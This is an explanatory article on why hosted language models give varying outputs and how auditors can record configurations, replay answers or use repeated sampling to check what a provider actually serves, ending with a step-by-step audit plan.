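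Results on ordinary question-answering vary too. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports accuracy differences of up to 15% across ten runs with five hosted models configured to be deterministic. Some tasks are more stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports a success rate close to 96% in all three runs of the same task with GPT-5.

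### Safety tests

Safety results can also depend on the engine. Pape and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Their success rate on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted them consistently. The researchers traced the causes of engine differences only on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, so it's unclear how much of the 8.9-point gap came from hidden defaults such as the repetition penalty.

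A single system can also refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures this disagreement with a flip rate, which averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt and describes temperature 0 as the most stable setting. But if the service normally runs at temperature 1, an audit at temperature 0 measures behaviour that customers may never see.

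Three samples are also too few to find rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 20 attempts, three samples have a 14% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 samples.

The overall failure rate can be steadier than the result for any one prompt. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, ran 60 cases three times, and the total number of successful attacks stayed fairly stable. The count varied by at most one in 27 of its 30 risk categories, but the categories averaged only two cases each, so the count could not vary much.

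### When the output becomes research data

Economists and other social scientists increasingly use language models to turn text into data, and decoding affects their results in the same way. In *Randomness In Large Language Models* (July 2026), Coqueret, Llull and colleagues used models to classify the sentiment of corporate filings, then examined how variation in those labels affected regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another.

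A simple case shows why the regressions can change. If each sentiment score contains random error unrelated to anything else, the estimated slope shrinks by the factor

true variance / (true variance + error variance)

With a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, an effect of 10 would appear as 8. Averaging five independent scores for each filing would cut the error variance to 0.05 and raise the estimate to about 9.5.

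Averaging repeated runs of one model can't remove an error that the model makes every time. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) compared seven models' scores for transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and uncertainty. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.52, and changing the model could change the sign of a regression coefficient. A researcher who averaged a hundred runs of one model would get a precise answer, but another model might give a contradictory one.

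Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages (the data and code that let others repeat a study), with guidance for authors and the journal data editors who check these packages. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a commercial service, and that running an open-weight model locally helps only if the researcher controls the whole hardware and software stack. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, software and date of access, along with the variation across several runs.

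### The audit record

Those details are enough for another researcher to repeat a study, but an auditor who may need to replay a particular answer has to record more detail.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and prompt template | Identify the model and the way the server prepares its input |
| Exact input tokens | Reveal inserted dates, system prompts and extra markers |
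| Engine release, kernel versions and tuned kernel settings | Defaults and the order of additions can change after an update or a restart |
| Type and number of GPUs | Both affect rounding |
| Precision of the weights, calculations and cache | A server with BF16 weights may still use an 8-bit cache |
| Batching mode, prefix caching, speculative decoding and expert capacity | Determine whether other requests could have affected the answer |
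| Order of penalties, temperature and filters | The same values in a different order can leave different tokens |
| All sampler settings, including defaults | An unrequested penalty can lower a score by more than ten points |
| Random-number generator, drawing method, seed and position counter | Allow a verifier to regenerate each draw |
| Output tokens | The same text can correspond to more than one list of tokens |
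| Reported probabilities and the step that produced them | Values from before and after filtering differ |
| Time, endpoint and any retries | Show which version answered and whether the server discarded other answers |

This record takes little space. At four bytes per token, a 1,000-token answer takes four kilobytes, and requests with the same configuration can share one description of it. Storing every logit for the same answer would take about 512 megabytes with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, but a verifier with the weights can recompute them.

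An audit should separately record the stage at which the reported probabilities were computed, because an auditor may use them as evidence about the sampler. If they were computed before filtering, they can't show whether top-p removed a token. If they were computed after temperature and filtering, they will differ from the model's raw probabilities even when the sampler is correct.

An outside auditor usually can't fill in the whole table. For commercial services, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every request setting, and any version information the service returns. For a router, which forwards requests to other companies, they also recommend recording the routing policy, the provider that handled each request, and whether the router could retry or switch providers.

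A law or contract that requires an audit should name this configuration as well as the model. If it names only the model, a provider could pass the evaluation on a carefully configured server and then serve customers the same weights with a different precision, prompt template or sampler. If the provider has suitable hardware, attestation can link the record's software entries to the code a machine loaded.

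### What commercial services offer

Hosted services don't currently guarantee deterministic output, according to *GYROval*, which quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that even at temperature zero, results "will not be fully deterministic". Some services don't let users set the temperature at all, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* found when it tested GPT-5. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that some models reject temperature zero when their reasoning mode is on. It omits the setting from those requests and marks the results with an asterisk because they don't come from greedy decoding.

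OpenAI has accepted seeds for some models, including GPT-4o mini, which Rinberg and colleagues used in their experiment. But AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers still varied with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. A seed therefore helps an auditor mainly when someone with the weights can replay the answer.

Pape and colleagues recommend that services return a system fingerprint, a short identifier that changes when the serving configuration changes. If the fingerprint changes during an evaluation, the auditor should analyse the results from before and after the change separately. Even if it stays the same, the auditor needs to know which changes would have altered it, because a provider might update the fingerprint for new weights but not for a new attention kernel.

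Without such an identifier, an auditor can measure how much a service varies by sending the same request repeatedly. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* proposes expressing the variation at a nominal temperature of zero as an equivalent temperature. This would let an auditor compare services on one scale, but a single number can't identify the cause.

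### Exact replay or repeated sampling?

People who want exact replay think an auditor should be able to recompute an answer and compare it with the original. With fixed hardware and batch-invariant software, the verifier can run the model once and check for equality, as Karvonen and colleagues note. Any mismatch then shows that something changed, without debate over sample sizes or thresholds. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary across providers, because companies use different GPUs and kernels.

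Coqueret and colleagues instead treat each output as one draw from a distribution. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) also argues that exact reproducibility isn't the ultimate goal of research. It compares a nearly reproducible model to a conscientious research assistant who would label the same document almost the same way each time. It adds that insisting on exact reproducibility forces researchers to use temperature zero, which often gives worse output.

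The comparison with an assistant works when the deviations are harmless and nobody benefits from them. It doesn't help an auditor who suspects a provider has substituted a cheaper model. Repeated sampling would measure the cheaper model's accuracy well, but it could miss the substitution if the two models had similar scores.

Exact replay has the opposite weakness, since it can confirm a calculation but not the model's usual performance. If a model averages 80% on a benchmark but scores 84% with one seed, every exact rerun with that seed will also give 84%. Likewise, replaying one safe answer doesn't show how often the same prompt would produce a dangerous one.

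| Audit question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Did the declared model and sampler produce this answer? | Replay |
| Did a sampler fault change a few tokens? | Replay of many answers |
| How often does the service give harmful answers? | Repeated sampling at the settings customers use |
| Is one model more accurate than another? | Repeated sampling on the same questions |
| Has a closed service changed since the last audit? | Repeated sampling on both dates |
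| Did a logged answer that caused harm come from the model? | Replay, if the log is trustworthy |

Comparing the text of two separate runs is a poor way to answer any of these questions. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI systems for regulated firms, did not score reproducibility for one task that involved summarising company filings, because two runs never produced identical prose. Replay avoids this problem because it starts from the finished summary.

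Recorded seeds can also help with repeated sampling. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* proposes giving the models being compared the same source of randomness. Each random draw then tends to affect the models in the same way, so less of the difference between their results comes from chance.

An auditor who uses sampling also has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* suggests, for example, accepting a replication within two standard deviations of the original average. This rule works for checking whether a study's result was typical, but it is a poor safety margin because it allows larger losses when the evaluation is noisier. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, it would accept a loss of 3.5 points. The margin should depend on how much harm a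 loss would cause.

Companies rarely set such a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 sources that made claims about compressed models and found none that declared a numerical margin beforehand. Three of the sources, all from Red Hat, published individual outputs for some benchmarks but not for the ones behind the claim being examined. Without those outputs, outsiders can't count how many answers got worse and how many improved.

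### A worked audit plan

A company buying access to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a provider that advertises BF16 weights can't tell from the model's name alone what it will get. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers offering the same number of open-weight models can differ in the variants they serve and how much text they accept. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on problems from the 2025 AIME. Scores in its table range from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, although the caption puts the gap at 12.5. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so either gap would be weak evidence of a real difference between endpoints unless each endpoint was tested on every problem many times.

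The company's auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, write down what would count as a failure. One criterion could be a replay score higher than 99% of honest batches produce. Another could be a loss of two points on 500 questions typical of the company's work.

2. Download the weights from the developer, record their hash, and run them in BF16 on a fixed release of a known engine. Use each type of GPU that the provider might reasonably have, and prepare 8-bit and 4-bit versions for comparison.

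3. Ask the provider for the record described above, especially the output tokens, prompt template, sampler code and seeds. If the company uses a router, fix the provider and turn off automatic switching.

4. Send 200 varied prompts at temperature zero and collect 100 tokens from each answer. Spread them over several days and mix them with normal requests so that the provider can't easily recognise the audit. If the provider supplies seeds and its sampling rule, collect another 20,000 tokens at the temperature that customers use.

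5. Replay the answers on the reference system. If the score is too high, change one reference setting at a time, such as the template, the start-of-text marker, the repetition penalty or the precision. If the mismatches disappear when the reference uses a penalty of 1.1, the provider probably has an undeclared penalty.

6. Put the 500 questions to both systems ten times each, at the customers' temperature and with a different seed for every attempt. Compare the results question by question.

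7. Test the prompts with the most serious possible consequences separately, with at least 59 attempts each if a failure rate of one in 20 would be unacceptable.

Open-ended prompts are best for step 4. A small change d in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is largest when p is 0.5 and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the same pattern on several types of GPU, with significant variation at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Open-ended prompts produce more of these mid-range probabilities, so they will reveal more faults but also more harmless rounding differences. The auditor therefore has to set the threshold using the same kinds of prompt.

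The ten attempts in step 6 make the two-point criterion workable. At 80% accuracy, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.16. Suppose half of this comes from random sampling and half from differences between questions. Because both systems answer the same questions, the differences in difficulty largely cancel, and the standard error of the gap between their scores is

√(2 × 0.08 / 5,000) = 0.0057

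or about 0.6 points. If the two scores are nearly equal, the auditor can rule out a two-point loss on these questions. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss would take about 25 attempts per question on each system.

If the replay passes but the provider's accuracy is too low, the auditor should check whether both tests used the same endpoint, settings and dates. A temperature-zero replay may have missed a fault in the random draw or in top-p. If the replay fails but the accuracy is acceptable, the company can use the service only if it accepts an undeclared change whose effects on other tasks it hasn't measured. In either case, the auditor should keep the individual answers and repeat a smaller version of the test on unannounced dates, since the provider can change the configuration after the audit.
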